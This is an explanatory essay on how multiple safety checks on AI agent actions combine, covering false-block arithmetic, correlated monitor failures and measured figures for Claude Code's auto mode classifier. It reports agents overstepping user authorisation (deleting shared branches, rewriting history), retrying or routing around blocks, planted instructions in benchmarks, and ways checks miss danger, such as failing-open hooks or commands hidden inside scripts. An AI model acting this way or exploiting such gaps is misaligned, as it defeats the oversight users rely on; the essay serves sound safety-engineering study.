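# Multiple safety vetoes on AI agent actions: paralysis, rubber-stamping and unsafe defaults

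## What does it mean for several checks to hold a veto?

An AI agent is a program in which a language model pursues a goal by taking actions, such as editing files, running commands, sending messages or operating other software, and uses the result of each action to decide on the next. Some of these actions are irreversible, so the people who build and deploy agents add checks that screen proposed actions before they run. A check may be a written rule, a classifier (a model that sorts actions into acceptable and unacceptable), a second AI model or a person. Many agents have several checks, and often each one holds a veto, meaning that it can stop an action even if the others would allow it.

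Designers add vetoes to make harmful actions less likely. But every veto can also block harmless actions, and some require a decision from a person who may already have too many to make.

### From a proposed action to an executed one

*Agentic Much?* (2026), a study of coding agent adoption on GitHub, defines such an agent as a language model running in a loop with access to tools. The model proposes a step, receives feedback and proposes another. To use a tool, it writes a tool call, which is text in a fixed format naming the tool and its inputs. The model cannot run anything itself. *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026) explains that a surrounding program, the harness, gives the model a list of tools and detects the calls it writes. For each tool, the harness may permit every use, ask a person to approve each use, or forbid the tool. The checks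 happen after the model writes a call and before the call runs.

One case will serve as an example throughout. Programmers keep parallel versions of a project, called branches, in a version-control system such as git. Some branches exist only on a programmer's own machine, and others are on a server that colleagues share. *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an engineering article by Anthropic about its coding agent, describes an incident in which a user asked the agent to "clean up old branches". The agent listed the branches on the shared server, built a pattern to pick out the old ones and issued a command to delete them. Anthropic wants its classifier to block that command because the request was vague, the deletion was irreversible and the user may have meant only the local branches.

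Suppose that a company has put four checks in front of this deletion.

- A permission rule compares the text of the command with lists of permitted and forbidden commands.
- A risk classifier judges whether the action fits what the user asked for. The one in Claude Code receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but not the tools' output, so the list of branches that came back from the server is not part of its evidence.
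- A data-protection rule, which the company wrote itself, refuses to delete any work that the company must keep for a set period.
- A human reviewer sees a prompt and answers it. In Claude Code the prompt shows a short description, the command itself and a few options, among them "Yes", "No" and a "Yes" that also stops future prompts for similar commands, according to Anthropic's documentation. Researchers still know little about how people interpret individual requests of this kind, as *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) points out.

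The stack is invented, but real ones resemble it. *Building an Internal Coding Agent at Zup* (2026) describes a company's agent whose command-line tool has a filter for particular commands, a mode in which a person must confirm each use, and a full log. Reading a file needs no confirmation, since it changes nothing and a prompt for every file would slow the work intolerably. Claude Code has a longer sequence, for which Anthropic lists six steps per tool call: hooks (scripts that a user or company supplies), rules that deny, rules that ask, the session's general permission mode, rules that allow, and finally a function through which the developer's program can prompt a person for a decision.

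### Four verdicts and two errors

A check can return one of four verdicts: allow the action, change it, escalate it (pass the decision to a person) or block it. The table lists these verdicts from most permissive to most restrictive, with their names in two existing schemes. One scheme comes from Besanson's *One Gate Is Not Enough* (2026), a formal study of how checks on AI agents combine, and the other from Anthropic's guide to hooks.

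| Verdict | What happens to the branch deletion | Besanson's term | Claude Code hooks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | It runs as proposed | admit | allow |
| Change | A narrower version runs, for example on merged branches only | substitute or degrade | no separate verdict |
| Escalate | It waits for a person | escalate | ask or defer |
| Block | It does not run, and the agent receives a refusal | block | deny |

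Besanson calls this order a policy of one system, not a law. The distinction that matters for safety is between verdicts that let something execute (allow, change) and those that let nothing execute (escalate, block).

When several checks judge the same action, the usual method is to take the most restrictive verdict. Number the verdicts from 0 for allow to 3 for block, and the combined verdict of *n* checks is

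V = max(v₁, v₂, …, vₙ).

If the permission rule and the data-protection rule both return 0 and the classifier returns 2, the deletion goes to the human reviewer. If the data-protection rule returns 3, the deletion stops there and never reaches the reviewer. Under this all-must-approve rule, the action runs only if every check approves, so each check holds a veto.

Products follow this pattern with some exceptions. In Claude Code, a rule that denies an action always overrides a rule that allows it, even when the allowing rule is more specific. Docker's *Permissions* describes agent software that does the same. When one rule would ask a person and another would allow the action, Claude Code asks but Docker's software allows it. Some actions also never reach the later checks. In Claude Code, an allowing rule can settle a call before it reaches the developer's function at the end of the sequence,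 and Anthropic warns developers that safety checks placed only in that function will miss such calls. A person who comes last in the sequence can therefore veto only the calls that earlier steps pass along.

Checks make two kinds of error. One check may stop a harmless action, which is a false block, or all of them may let a harmful action through, which is a missed danger. A single crude rule can produce both. Git's "push" command uploads new work but can also delete a branch on a server, so a company might forbid every command that begins with "git push" to stop deletions. That rule also blocks harmless uploads, and it fails to match the same command in a slightly different spelling, as Anthropic notes in its documentation of such rules.

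Whether a refusal is an error can depend on facts unavailable to any of the checks. Blocking the deletion is a false block if the user did mean the shared branches and nobody needs them, but it is correct if one of them contains a colleague's unfinished work. This makes false blocks hard to count, because somebody has to establish afterwards what the user wanted and what the action would have done.

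### Why designers choose vetoes

The classic argument for refusing when in doubt comes from eight principles for protecting information in computers, published in 1975 by the computer scientists Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder. The principle of "fail-safe defaults", which they credit to E. Glaser, bases access on permission rather than exclusion. *Is ‘deny access’ a valid ‘fail-safe default’ principle for building security*, by Massacci, reprints their reasoning before criticising it. Saltzer and Schroeder argue that when a system lists what users may do, a faulty or missing entry usually leads to a refusal, so the designer's mistake soon comes to light. A mistake in a system that lists what users may not do tends to grant access, "a failure which may go unnoticed in normal use".

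This policy is now called deny by default, meaning the system refuses an action unless something explicitly permits it. Claude Code has a mode close to this, which refuses every call that would otherwise prompt the user. Anthropic recommends it for automated pipelines, where nobody is available to answer a prompt. Interactive sessions now usually start in a different mode, in which a classifier, rather than the user, reviews the riskier actions.

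Saltzer and Schroeder's argument applies less well to agents because it depends on somebody noticing the refusal. A person who cannot open a file will complain, but an agent that is refused will often look for another route and carry on. Claude Code notifies the user of a block and keeps a list of recent ones, which helps if the user is there to read it. In an unattended run, a faulty rule could refuse harmless actions for some time before anyone asked why the work was slow or incomplete.

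Another of the 1975 principles, "separation of privilege", supports having more than one veto. A lock that needs two keys is better than a lock that needs one, because different people or programs can hold the keys, so no single accident, deception or breach of trust is enough to open it. In the branch deletion example, the data-protection rule can still block the action if the classifier misjudges what the user wanted, because the rule does not depend on the user's wishes.

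There is also a mathematical reason. Besanson proves that if no check rewrites the action, adding a check never makes the whole stack more permissive. The proof is one line long: adding a number to a set cannot lower the set's maximum. For the same reason the order of the checks makes no difference to the combined verdict, and neither does running one of them twice. A designer can thus add a data-protection rule without studying the classifier first, confident that the new rule will not let through anything the old stack would have held. (Once a check may alter the action, this assurance lapses, since the other checks may have approved something that will not be what runs.)

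Scoring systems lack this property. Suppose each of the four checks gives the deletion a mark between 0 and 1, where 0 is a refusal, and the action runs if the marks add up to at least 3. If the data-protection rule gives 0 and the other three give 1 each, the deletion runs despite the refusal. According to Besanson, high marks from the other checks can override a refusal in a weighted sum exactly when the pass mark is no higher than the total weight minus the smallest single weight. Here that limit is 3, so a pass mark of 3.5 would restore every veto. In a test of three checks with five possible verdicts each, the worst combination of weights and pass mark let through 48 of the 98 cases in which at least one check had escalated or blocked. Besanson objects to using scores to decide whether an action meets the hard requirements, but not to using them to choose among actions that have already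 met them all.

The theorem is sound, but it assumes that adding a check doesn't change the verdicts of the others, which is a large assumption when one of the checks is a person. A reviewer who knows that a classifier has already passed an action may look at it less closely, so the two together could let through something the reviewer alone would have caught. Only evidence about people can show how often this happens.

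### When a check breaks

A check may crash, time out or lose its connection instead of returning a verdict. It fails closed if the action is then refused and fails open if the action is then allowed. The choice between the two is separate from deny by default, which governs actions that no rule mentions. A company could write a very strict data-protection rule and still have the check that enforces it fail open.

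Claude Code contains both arrangements. Anthropic explains that under server-side review, the software refuses an action if the classifier's server returns no verdict on it. But if a hook crashes or times out, the call ordinarily moves on to the next step. If the company in the example had written its data-protection rule as a hook and mistyped the script's location, the rule would never run and the deletion would go through three checks instead of four. If a hook exits with code 1, the conventional Unix signal for failure, and prints no valid decision, Claude Code treats it as broken and does not block the action. The hook has to exit with 2 to refuse the action. Anthropic advises administrators to watch for error notices the first time a new hook runs, and newer versions have a setting that makes a hook fail closed.

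There is little general guidance on which arrangement to choose. Massacci cites a US Department of Homeland Security catalogue of security measures that requires organisations to choose between failing open and failing closed, and observes that it gives no guidance on how to choose.

### Safety, liveness and what refusal costs

Giving several checks a veto protects what computer scientists call safety but puts liveness at risk. A safety property requires that some bad thing never happen, such as unmerged work disappearing from the server. A liveness property requires that some good thing eventually happen, such as the old branches being deleted. A safety violation occurs at an identifiable moment, but liveness, strictly defined, has no deadline, so a deletion that has waited a month for approval has not yet violated it. People who use agents need a stronger guarantee that the good thing will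 happen while it is still useful.

Besanson's theorem covers only safety. Each new check either shrinks the set of permitted actions or leaves it unchanged, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that any useful actions remain. In the extreme case, the system refuses everything. The newsletter Computer Things points out that a system that just sits there satisfies every safety property but never does anything good.

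A system that refuses everything is perfectly safe only if refusal is harmless, and that has to be established for each kind of action. It may not be harmless if the bad outcomes to avoid include those that happen because nobody acted. Massacci's criticism of the 1975 principle rests on this point. Saltzer and Schroeder could treat refusal as safe because they were writing about access to information, and a user who is refused more information keeps whatever they had before. Where software controls a physical object such as an aircraft, refusing a person's request for control can leave the object in a dangerous state. Agents that never control a machine can face the same problem. Refusing an agent's request to delete old branches only leaves some clutter, but if the agent asks to cancel a leaked password, the password keeps working for whoever found it until the request is approved.

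A stack of vetoes can go wrong in three main ways, even when each check seemed sensible to the person who added it. Paralysis means that the checks leave the agent no useful action it may take, or none in time. For example, every version of the branch deletion might meet some objection, or the only engineer who may approve it might be on holiday. Rubber-stamping means approving requests without examining them. An engineer who has confirmed forty harmless commands in a morning may confirm the next one without reading it, even though it deletes a colleague's work. This is often due to alert fatigue, the decline in attention to warnings when most of them turn out not to matter. An unsafe default is a refusal, stop or non-answer that is itself harmful in the situation, as with the leaked password. Fixing one of these problems can cause another. If an organisation escapes paralysis by escalating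 more decisions, its reviewers have more requests to handle and may rubber-stamp them.

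## How often will a stack of checks block a harmless action?

When every check can veto an action, the stack blocks at least as many harmless actions as its most error-prone check would block alone, and usually far more. How many more depends on how much the checks' mistakes overlap. The number is easiest to calculate when the mistakes are independent, meaning that one check's mistake on an action makes another check no more or less likely to get that action wrong.

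### The arithmetic of independent checks

Let aᵢ be the false-block rate of check *i*, the fraction of harmless actions that it stops. Let bᵢ be its miss rate, the fraction of dangerous actions that it lets through. The first check passes a harmless action with probability 1 − a₁. The second check passes a fraction 1 − a₂ of what remains, and so on down the stack, so

P(a harmless action runs) = (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂) … (1 − aₙ).

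The false-block rate of the whole stack, A, is 1 minus this product. A dangerous action runs only if every check misses it, so the miss rate of the whole stack is

B = b₁ × b₂ × … × bₙ.

The formula for B is the usual argument for layered protection, or "defence in depth". OpenAI lists this among the core principles of its safety work, according to *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025). *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the same formula and complains that "everyone recommends layers and nobody says what a layer is worth".

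Suppose that five checks each independently block 2% of harmless actions. A harmless action then passes all five with probability 0.98⁵, or about 0.904, so the stack blocks about 9.6% of harmless actions. An agent usually takes many actions to finish a task. If a task needs 50 harmless actions, the chance that none is blocked is 0.904⁵⁰, or about 0.6%. With a single check, it would be about 36%.

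The 0.6% figure also assumes that false blocks are independent across the actions in a task, which they probably aren't. A rule that blocks every "git push" will interrupt some tasks repeatedly and others not at all, so more than 0.6% of tasks would finish without a false block. The average would still be 4.8 false blocks per task (50 harmless actions at 9.6% each), however they are spread.

An agent may still finish a task after a false block if it finds another route or a person steps in. But retrying often fails, because the same text triggers the same check. *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment* (2026) cites measurements in which this cycle of retries and blocks raised the share of tasks that timed out from 13% to as much as 99%.

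### Why most blocks are mistakes

If dangerous actions are rare, even a fairly accurate stack can be wrong in most of its blocks. Suppose an agent proposes 10,000 actions, 10 of them dangerous, and the five checks catch all 10. They also stop 9.6% of the 9,990 harmless actions, or about 960. Only 10 of the 970 blocks, about 1%, are justified.

In general, if a fraction *r* of actions is dangerous,

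share of blocks that are justified = r(1 − B) / [r(1 − B) + (1 − r)A].

People tend to neglect *r* in this formula, a mistake known as the base-rate fallacy. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* applies the point to software that detects computer break-ins. Axelsson found that, under reasonable assumptions, the false alarm rate is the limiting factor on how useful such software is, and the rate required may be unattainably low. The same problem applies to the five checks. For half of their blocks to be justified, the stack could block only about 0.1% of harmless actions. That allows each check about 0.02%, a hundredth of the rate in the example.

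The result depends heavily on *r*, which a designer seldom knows. If someone were feeding the agent malicious instructions and 1 action in 10 were dangerous, the same five checks would block about 865 harmless actions and 1,000 dangerous ones.

The table shows what happens to the 10,000 actions as the stack grows, with the added assumption that each check lets through 20% of dangerous actions. All figures are expected values, so some counts of dangerous actions are fractions.

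| Number of checks | Harmless actions blocked | Dangerous actions missed | 50-action tasks with no false block |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 2 | 36% |
| 2 | 396 | 0.4 | 13% |
| 3 | 587 | 0.08 | 4.8% |
| 4 | 776 | 0.016 | 1.8% |
| 5 | 960 | 0.003 | 0.6% |

Each new check adds nearly the same number of false blocks, but has one-fifth as many dangerous actions left to catch as the check before it. Going from one check to two adds 196 false blocks and stops 1.6 more dangerous actions, or about 122 false blocks per dangerous action stopped. Going from four to five adds 184 false blocks and stops 0.013 more dangerous actions, or about 14,400 false blocks per dangerous action stopped. The fifth check therefore stops one additional dangerous action in about 780,000 actions. These figures are favourable because they assume the checks are independent.

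### What happens without independence

Without any assumption about how mistakes overlap, the individual rates still set limits on the stack's. Its false-block rate cannot be lower than the largest aᵢ, because that check alone stops that many harmless actions. Nor can it exceed the sum of the aᵢ, which it reaches when no harmless action trips two checks:

largest aᵢ ≤ A ≤ a₁ + a₂ + … + aₙ (and never more than 1).

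For missed dangers, the limit that matters is the upper one. A dangerous action gets through only if every check misses it, including the best one, so

B ≤ smallest bᵢ.

The stack reaches this limit when all the other checks also miss every danger that the best check misses. The possibilities for the five checks in the example are as follows.

| | Mistakes overlap completely | Independent mistakes | Mistakes overlap as little as possible |
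|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions blocked | 2% | 9.6% | 10% |
| Dangerous actions missed | 20% | 0.03% | 0% |

If the checks err independently, the rate of false blocks is near the high end of its possible range and the rate of missed dangers is near the low end. A designer who wrongly assumes independence could therefore overestimate false blocks about fivefold and underestimate missed dangers by a factor of 625.

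Checks can miss the same dangerous actions yet block different harmless ones, so a stack can be more obstructive than a single check without being any safer. In the branch-deletion example, the permission rule might stop a harmless upload because the command begins with "git push". The classifier might stop a harmless clean-up because the request was vague, and the data-protection rule might stop the removal of a test file whose name resembles a customer record. These false blocks have separate causes, so they add up. Suppose the agent then deletes the shared branches by running a script called "tidy", and each check is given only the command that starts the script. All of them miss the deletion for the same reason. Another check that reads the same command would add more false blocks and still miss the deletion. A stack like this could block 10% of harmless actions and miss 20% of dangerous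 ones, which is the worst entry in each row of the table.

### Do real checks fail together?

The most direct evidence on agents comes from *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026), which tested several checks on 1,119 labelled agent actions. Of these, 560 should have been blocked, 180 called only for a warning, and 379 were harmless. One check was a set of 174 rules, each looking for a pattern in the action's text. The others were judges, chat models that read the action and return a verdict.

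The rules missed 13.4% of the 560 dangerous actions, and one of the judges missed 10.5%. If their misses were independent, both would have missed the same action 1.4% of the time, close to the measured 1.3% (7 actions). Two judges that each missed 10.5% would have both missed 1.1% if their misses were independent, but they both missed 5.2% (29 actions). Adding the second judge therefore stopped 30 more dangerous actions, compared with about 53 if the judges' misses had been independent.

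Yang converts such results into an equivalent number of independent checks by dividing the logarithm of the joint miss rate by the logarithm of the geometric mean of the individual miss rates. For the two judges this is ln 0.052 / ln 0.105, or about 1.3. When escalations were counted as failures to stop the action, any two judges were worth 1.2 to 1.4 independent checks, and the rules plus a judge were worth 1.9 to 2.1.

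Using judges from different companies made little difference. A judge from DeepSeek paired with one from OpenAI was worth about 1.3 checks, no better than two from the same company. This fits earlier evidence, reviewed in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026), that models from different providers pick the same wrong answer more often than chance would produce. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes a similar result for human programmers. In a classic experiment by Knight and Leveson, programmers independently wrote software to one specification. Their programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if the failures were independent, since people with similar training make similar mistakes on the same hard parts of a problem.

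Part of the overlap may occur because some dangerous actions are hard for any judge to recognise. Yang estimated that this shared difficulty accounts for between 32% and 62% of the overlap, depending on how difficulty was measured. The rest could have many causes.

A list of rules plus a judge can still be an unsafe pair. On actions involving cloud services, which the rules were not written for, the rules missed 53% of the dangerous ones. A check that misses that many adds little protection, even if it is independent of the other check. On another team's collection of risky commands, where every check missed most cases, the rules and judges fell about midway between independence and complete overlap. Yang's formal tests also did not establish independence for any pair of checks, and the experiment did not include attackers who adapted to get past them. I think the contrast between the two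 kinds of pair is well supported, but the near-perfect match with the product rule is partly due to which actions Yang tested.

Checks that work differently miss different dangers, which is the reason for combining them, but they also block different harmless actions, so nearly all of their false blocks add up. In the same data, the rules raised a false alarm on 17 harmless actions. Four of the five judges each flagged at most one of those actions, and the DeepSeek judge flagged six. The judges' false-alarm rates ran from about 1% to 20% across models and test conditions, so 2% per check is not too high an assumption.

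A check's individual accuracy was a poor guide to its value in a stack. Yang added a pack of cloud rules that cut the rules' miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1%. The stack as a whole still missed exactly as many dangerous actions as before, because any three of the judges together would already have stopped every action that the pack newly caught.

Comparisons of this kind can make a larger stack look better than it is, because it also blocks more harmless actions. Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, controlled for this with seven monitors that screen requests to a chat model. When each monitor was set to flag 1% of ordinary requests, the best one missed 153 of 344 harmful requests that the model was willing to answer. The best pair missed 108 but flagged 1.8% of ordinary requests, and the best single monitor missed 116 when allowed the same 1.8%. When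 Karne held the pairs to 1%, no pair in which either monitor could raise the flag beat the best monitor alone. All seven together, held to 1%, missed 184. Fifteen of the 21 possible pairs missed the same requests more often than they would if their misses were independent. Making an existing check stricter may therefore achieve as much as adding another, for the same number of false blocks.

Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, measured how often a stack of seven safeguards around a small chat model blocked harmless requests and how often it let harmful ones through. Much of the joint failure on harmful requests occurred because some requests were harder for any safeguard to catch. Wherever the comparison was precise enough to judge, the full stack let through more harmful requests than separate tests of the safeguards had suggested.

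Their results on harmless requests are more surprising. Out of 100 prompts, the worst safeguard refused 39 on its own. If the seven safeguards had refused independently, the expected number of prompts refused by at least one would be 81. The actual number was 60, so the false refusals overlapped a good deal. A stack that blocked a prompt whenever any safeguard refused it alone would have blocked exactly those 60. The assembled stack refused 83, including 23 that no safeguard had refused alone.

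The extra refusals arose because two of the safeguards alter the model's prompt. One adds instructions to it and the other replaces it with several altered copies, so the safeguards in the assembled stack were no longer checking the same input they had checked in isolation. This is the exception to Besanson's theorem. On a second set of 400 harmless prompts, the assembled stack refused 398. These were requests to an older chat model rather than agent actions, so the rates probably don't carry over. A designer still has to measure the false-block rate of the assembled stack, because neither the product rule nor the bounds cover checks that alter one another's input.

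### When should one objection be enough?

The figures so far show how many errors occur, but not how serious each one is. The economists Sah and Stiglitz (1986) added that step in *The Architecture of Economic Systems*, which compares bureaucracies with markets. They observed that everyone who judges projects sometimes rejects good ones and accepts bad ones, and asked how these mistakes combine in different organisations.

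They compared two arrangements. In a hierarchy, a project goes ahead only if both of two reviewers approve it, which is the all-must-approve rule. In a polyarchy, it goes ahead if either reviewer approves, much as an inventor whom one firm turns away can try another. The model is simplest in *Human Fallibility and Economic Organization* (1985), a shorter paper by the same economists. A fraction α of projects is good and earns x₁, while the rest are bad and lose x₂. Each reviewer approves a good project with probability p₁ and a bad one with the lower probability p₂. The chances that a project goes ahead are then:

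- in a hierarchy, p₁² for a good project and p₂² for a bad one;
- in a polyarchy, p₁(2 − p₁) for a good project and p₂(2 − p₂) for a bad one.

A polyarchy thus accepts more projects of both kinds. The difference between p(2 − p) and p² is 2p(1 − p), which is exactly the probability that the two reviewers disagree. This makes sense, since the arrangements treat a project differently only when the reviewers split. The hierarchy does better if projects with split verdicts lose money on average, that is, if

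α x₁ p₁(1 − p₁) < (1 − α) x₂ p₂(1 − p₂).

For agent actions, p₁ is 1 minus the false-block rate and p₂ is the miss rate. With the earlier figures (2% false blocks, 20% misses, 1 action in 1,000 dangerous), the condition becomes x₂ > 122 x₁. Two vetoes are therefore better than letting either check approve an action on its own if a dangerous action does more than about 122 times as much harm as a harmless one does good. This matches the 122 false blocks per danger stopped in the table because both calculations are based on the actions on which the two checks disagree.

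For the branch deletion, the condition is easy to meet, because losing a week of a colleague's work is far worse than delaying 122 routine commands. So a veto can be worthwhile even though 99% of its blocks are mistakes, if each mistake does little enough harm. In the model, however, a rejected project has a value of zero. When refusal itself does harm, as with the leaked password, that harm has to be included in x₁, which makes the threshold much harder to reach.

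Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, extended the model to any number of reviewers and any required number of approvals. Requiring all *n* to approve is best when

(1 − α)x₂ / (αx₁) > [(1 − p₁)/(1 − p₂)] × (p₁/p₂)ⁿ⁻¹.

With five checks and the same error rates, requiring all five approvals gives a better result than requiring four only if a dangerous action does more than about 14,400 times as much harm as a harmless one does good. Some actions, such as deleting a production database, may well be that harmful. Most of what an agent does in a day surely is not, which is an argument against putting every action through the same stack of checks.

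These thresholds depend on the strong assumptions that reviewers are equally good, pass on only a yes or a no, and judge independently. When two checks share blind spots, a second veto stops fewer dangers than the formula predicts, so the harm must be greater to justify it. The model also leaves out the time reviews take. According to *The robustness of optimal organizational architectures*, a later note on the model, pure hierarchies and polyarchies are seldom the best available designs.

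When the reviewers are people, the assumption most likely to fail is that their error rates stay fixed. In the 1985 discussion version of *The Architecture of Economic Systems*, Sah and Stiglitz let reviewers choose how strict to be. Reviewers in a hierarchy become more lenient than those in a polyarchy, because each knows that the other will also examine the project. In one worked example with equal gains and losses, the polyarchy earns more when most projects are bad, which reverses the earlier advice. This happens because its reviewers protect themselves by raising their standards, while good projects still get a second chance.

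## How often do automated checks on AI agents block harmless actions in practice?

The 2% false-block rate in the worked examples was an assumption. Measured rates range from 0% to 100% because researchers have tested very different checks and actions. Some studies report the share of actions blocked, and others the share of tasks with at least one block, which is much higher for the same check. Among widely used products, some of the most detailed published figures are for the classifier in Claude Code's "auto mode".

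### How auto mode decides

Auto mode, which Anthropic introduced in March 2026, replaces most approval prompts with a classifier. Each tool call falls into one of three tiers.

- **Tier 1** holds calls that a built-in list or the user's own settings allow. The built-in list covers tools that cannot change anything, such as those for reading files and searching text.
- **Tier 2** holds edits to files inside the project folder. These run without the classifier, because the user can review them later through version control.
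- **Tier 3** holds everything else, including shell commands, web requests and changes to files outside the project. Only these calls go to the classifier.

When a user enters auto mode, Claude Code disables any allow rule broad enough to permit arbitrary code, such as one that allows every Python command. Otherwise, the commands that could do the most damage would skip the classifier.

The branch deletion is a shell command, so it reaches the third tier, where the classifier works in two stages. The first stage has an instruction to "err on the side of blocking" and produces a single yes or no. Calls it allows run, and calls it flags go to the second stage, which receives the same input but with a different final instruction, to reason carefully before deciding. Most calls pass the first stage, so the slower second stage seldom runs. *Shall We Approve?* (2026), an outside study from October,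 describes the same two-stage design.

Anthropic tested both stages on 10,000 real tool calls by its employees, 52 real "overeager" actions (in which the agent went beyond what the user authorised) and 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data.

| | Harmless calls blocked | Overeager actions missed | Data leaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

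The second stage clears about 95% of the harmless calls that the first stage flags, but it also clears about 11% of the overeager actions that the first stage catches. Either stage can approve an action, so together they form what Sah and Stiglitz call a polyarchy.

If 1 action in 1,000 is dangerous, as in the earlier examples, the second stage prevents about 810 false blocks over 10,000 screened calls but lets through about one more dangerous action. Using the first stage alone would be better only if a dangerous action did more harm than about 780 false blocks. A dangerous action on a production database could plausibly do that much harm, and Anthropic advises against replacing careful human review with auto mode on high-stakes infrastructure. For ordinary programming, an agent would be very tiresome to use if one in twelve of its screened calls were wrongly blocked.

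A second check is sometimes less effective than this. In *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (2026), a reasoning model reviewed the calls that a stricter first check had flagged. It cleared only 23 of 73 harmless calls (31.5%), and about a third of harmless tasks still contained a flagged call. But it was also safer. In a version of the system that exempted read-only calls, it cleared none of the 242 flagged harmful calls and 9 of the 41 flagged harmless ones.

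In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, auto mode's classifier had recognised the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented to it. For example, a user asks the agent to "clean up the PR" (a pull request, a proposed change to shared code), and the classifier accepts this as permission to overwrite the branch's history. When Anthropic tried giving the classifier only the tool calls, without the user messages that could show consent, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things that users had plainly requested.

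The miss rate is much less certain than the false-block rate. The 17% figure represents 9 of 52 actions, which is compatible with a true rate of about 9% to 30%. The 52 actions also include only those that somebody noticed, either by refusing them at the time or by flagging them afterwards. (The first stage's 6.6% is not a whole number of actions, so it is presumably an average over repeated runs.)

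The 0.4% figure is based on about 40 blocked calls and is fairly precise, but it covers only Anthropic employees. By default, the classifier trusts only the code repository the user is working in. A company whose agents use many other services may see more false blocks until it lists those services as trusted. If the first two tiers would have allowed some of the 10,000 calls anyway, the false-block rate among calls that reach the classifier is higher than 0.4%.

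Anthropic has since changed the classifier, mainly by giving it more information about the repository. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that the classifier's miss rate on synthetic attacks from the safety organisation Apollo Research fell from 12% to 7%, and that it blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in a study with 1,053 paid testers. The announcement gives no new false-block rate, so it is unclear whether the stricter classifier also blocks more harmless actions.

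### What a false block costs

Suppose a session sends 200 calls to the classifier. If errors are independent, the chance of at least one false block is 1 − 0.996²⁰⁰, or about 55%. Such a session would have 0.8 false blocks on average, or 17 with the first stage alone.

Actual sessions seem to have fewer blocks. Anthropic reports that about 10% of sessions at Gusto, a payroll software company, contain a denial of any kind, justified or not. A false-block rate of 0.4% would produce that figure if a typical session had only about 26 screened calls. Alternatively, the blocks may cluster in a few sessions.

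If every false block ended the session, more than half of the 200-call sessions would fail. Auto mode instead returns the refusal to the agent as the result of its tool call, with a reason and an instruction to find a safer route without working around the block. Anthropic found that a false block then leads to a single retry, and that the agent usually finds an alternative. In the branch example, the agent could delete only the local branches, or it could ask whether the user meant the shared ones too. The classifier then considers the user's answer, so it may allow the same deletion the second time. Auto mode never approves some actions, such as sending secrets to an outside destination. A user who wants to do this has to leave auto mode or run the command personally.

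How much a refusal explains can strongly affect what the agent does next. Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, tested this on small open models that were managing simulated computer infrastructure. An agent proposed an operation, the state of the system changed before the operation ran, and a guard correctly blocked it. No retry was safe, so every retry was a mistake. The researchers varied the notice that the agent received across 1,839 such blocks:

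| What the notice contained | Share of blocks after which the agent retried |
|---|---|
| The record's version has changed, with a possibly outdated copy of the record | 48.2% |
| The record's version has changed, with its current state | 26.6% |
| A precondition has failed, with the current state | 5.2% |
| Which precondition failed, and the value observed | 1.6% |

A vague refusal led to many more attempts at the same forbidden action. A specific reason probably also helps an agent find another route after a false block, but the experiment covered only justified blocks, so this would need a separate test.

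Even a well-explained block can make a task fail if the agent has no other way to complete it. *TACT-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of conversational attacks on tool-using agents, included 1,242 harmless episodes for each defence it tested. One defence, Policy-Guard, blocked at least one call in 307 of them (24.7%). It held 175 authorised calls until the agent completed a missing step, such as getting explicit confirmation, and then let them through. It never approved another 147 authorised calls, which fell in 101 episodes, and 100 of those episodes failed.

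Some of the 100 would probably have failed anyway, since total failures rose by only 83, from 91 without the defence to 174 with it. Still, a plain count of blocked calls would not distinguish a short delay from a failed task. A second defence, Tool-Guard, blocked calls in only 2.6% of harmless episodes, and the task authorised none of those calls.

In auto mode, Claude Code also stops an agent after 3 consecutive denials or 20 in total and asks the user to approve or reject actions manually. In a "headless" run, which a script starts and nobody watches, the process ends instead. The limits are a backstop against an agent that keeps trying to do something the user would not want, either because it is overeager or because an attacker has taken control of it.

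Scattered false blocks should almost never trigger these limits. At a false-block rate of 0.4%, the chance that three given calls in a row are all falsely blocked is about 1 in 16 million if the errors are independent, and 20 false blocks would take about 5,000 screened calls on average. But retries of a blocked action tend to be blocked too, so an agent whose task depends on one misjudged action can reach the three-denial limit within a minute. If a user is present, this causes one interruption. In an overnight run, the agent does no more work that night and may have stopped halfway through a change. Headless runs start in manual mode, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), so operators have to choose this arrangement.

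*GuardianAgentBench* (2026) describes a similar design that applies its limit to a single call. The guardrail gives the agent corrective feedback and several chances to fix the call. If the agent runs out of chances, the guardrail blocks the call permanently and sends a person the full history, including the feedback.

### Why harmless actions set off checks

Many false blocks occur because the harmless and harmful versions of an action look the same. Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, using recorded runs from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents do banking, travel, messaging and office tasks while attackers plant instructions in the material the agents read. The researchers wrote five general rules, each requiring prior approval for a type of risky action, such as a payment, a deletion or an outgoing message,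 and checked which runs broke a rule.

At least one rule fired on 70.1% of the successful attacks, but also on 36 of 123 runs without an attack (29.3%, with a 95% interval from 22.0% to 37.8%). Among the harmless runs, the rate was 79.2% for banking and 11.1% for travel. A banking agent has to make payments, so a rule about payments will fire on its ordinary work.

The format of the recordings accounts for much of this. In AgentDojo, the user sends only one message, at the start, so no approval can appear later and the rules become a list of risky action types. The result might be quite different for agents that ask before acting. In recordings from τ-bench, a benchmark that instructs agents to seek confirmation, users gave explicit permission before a change in 52.5% of runs.

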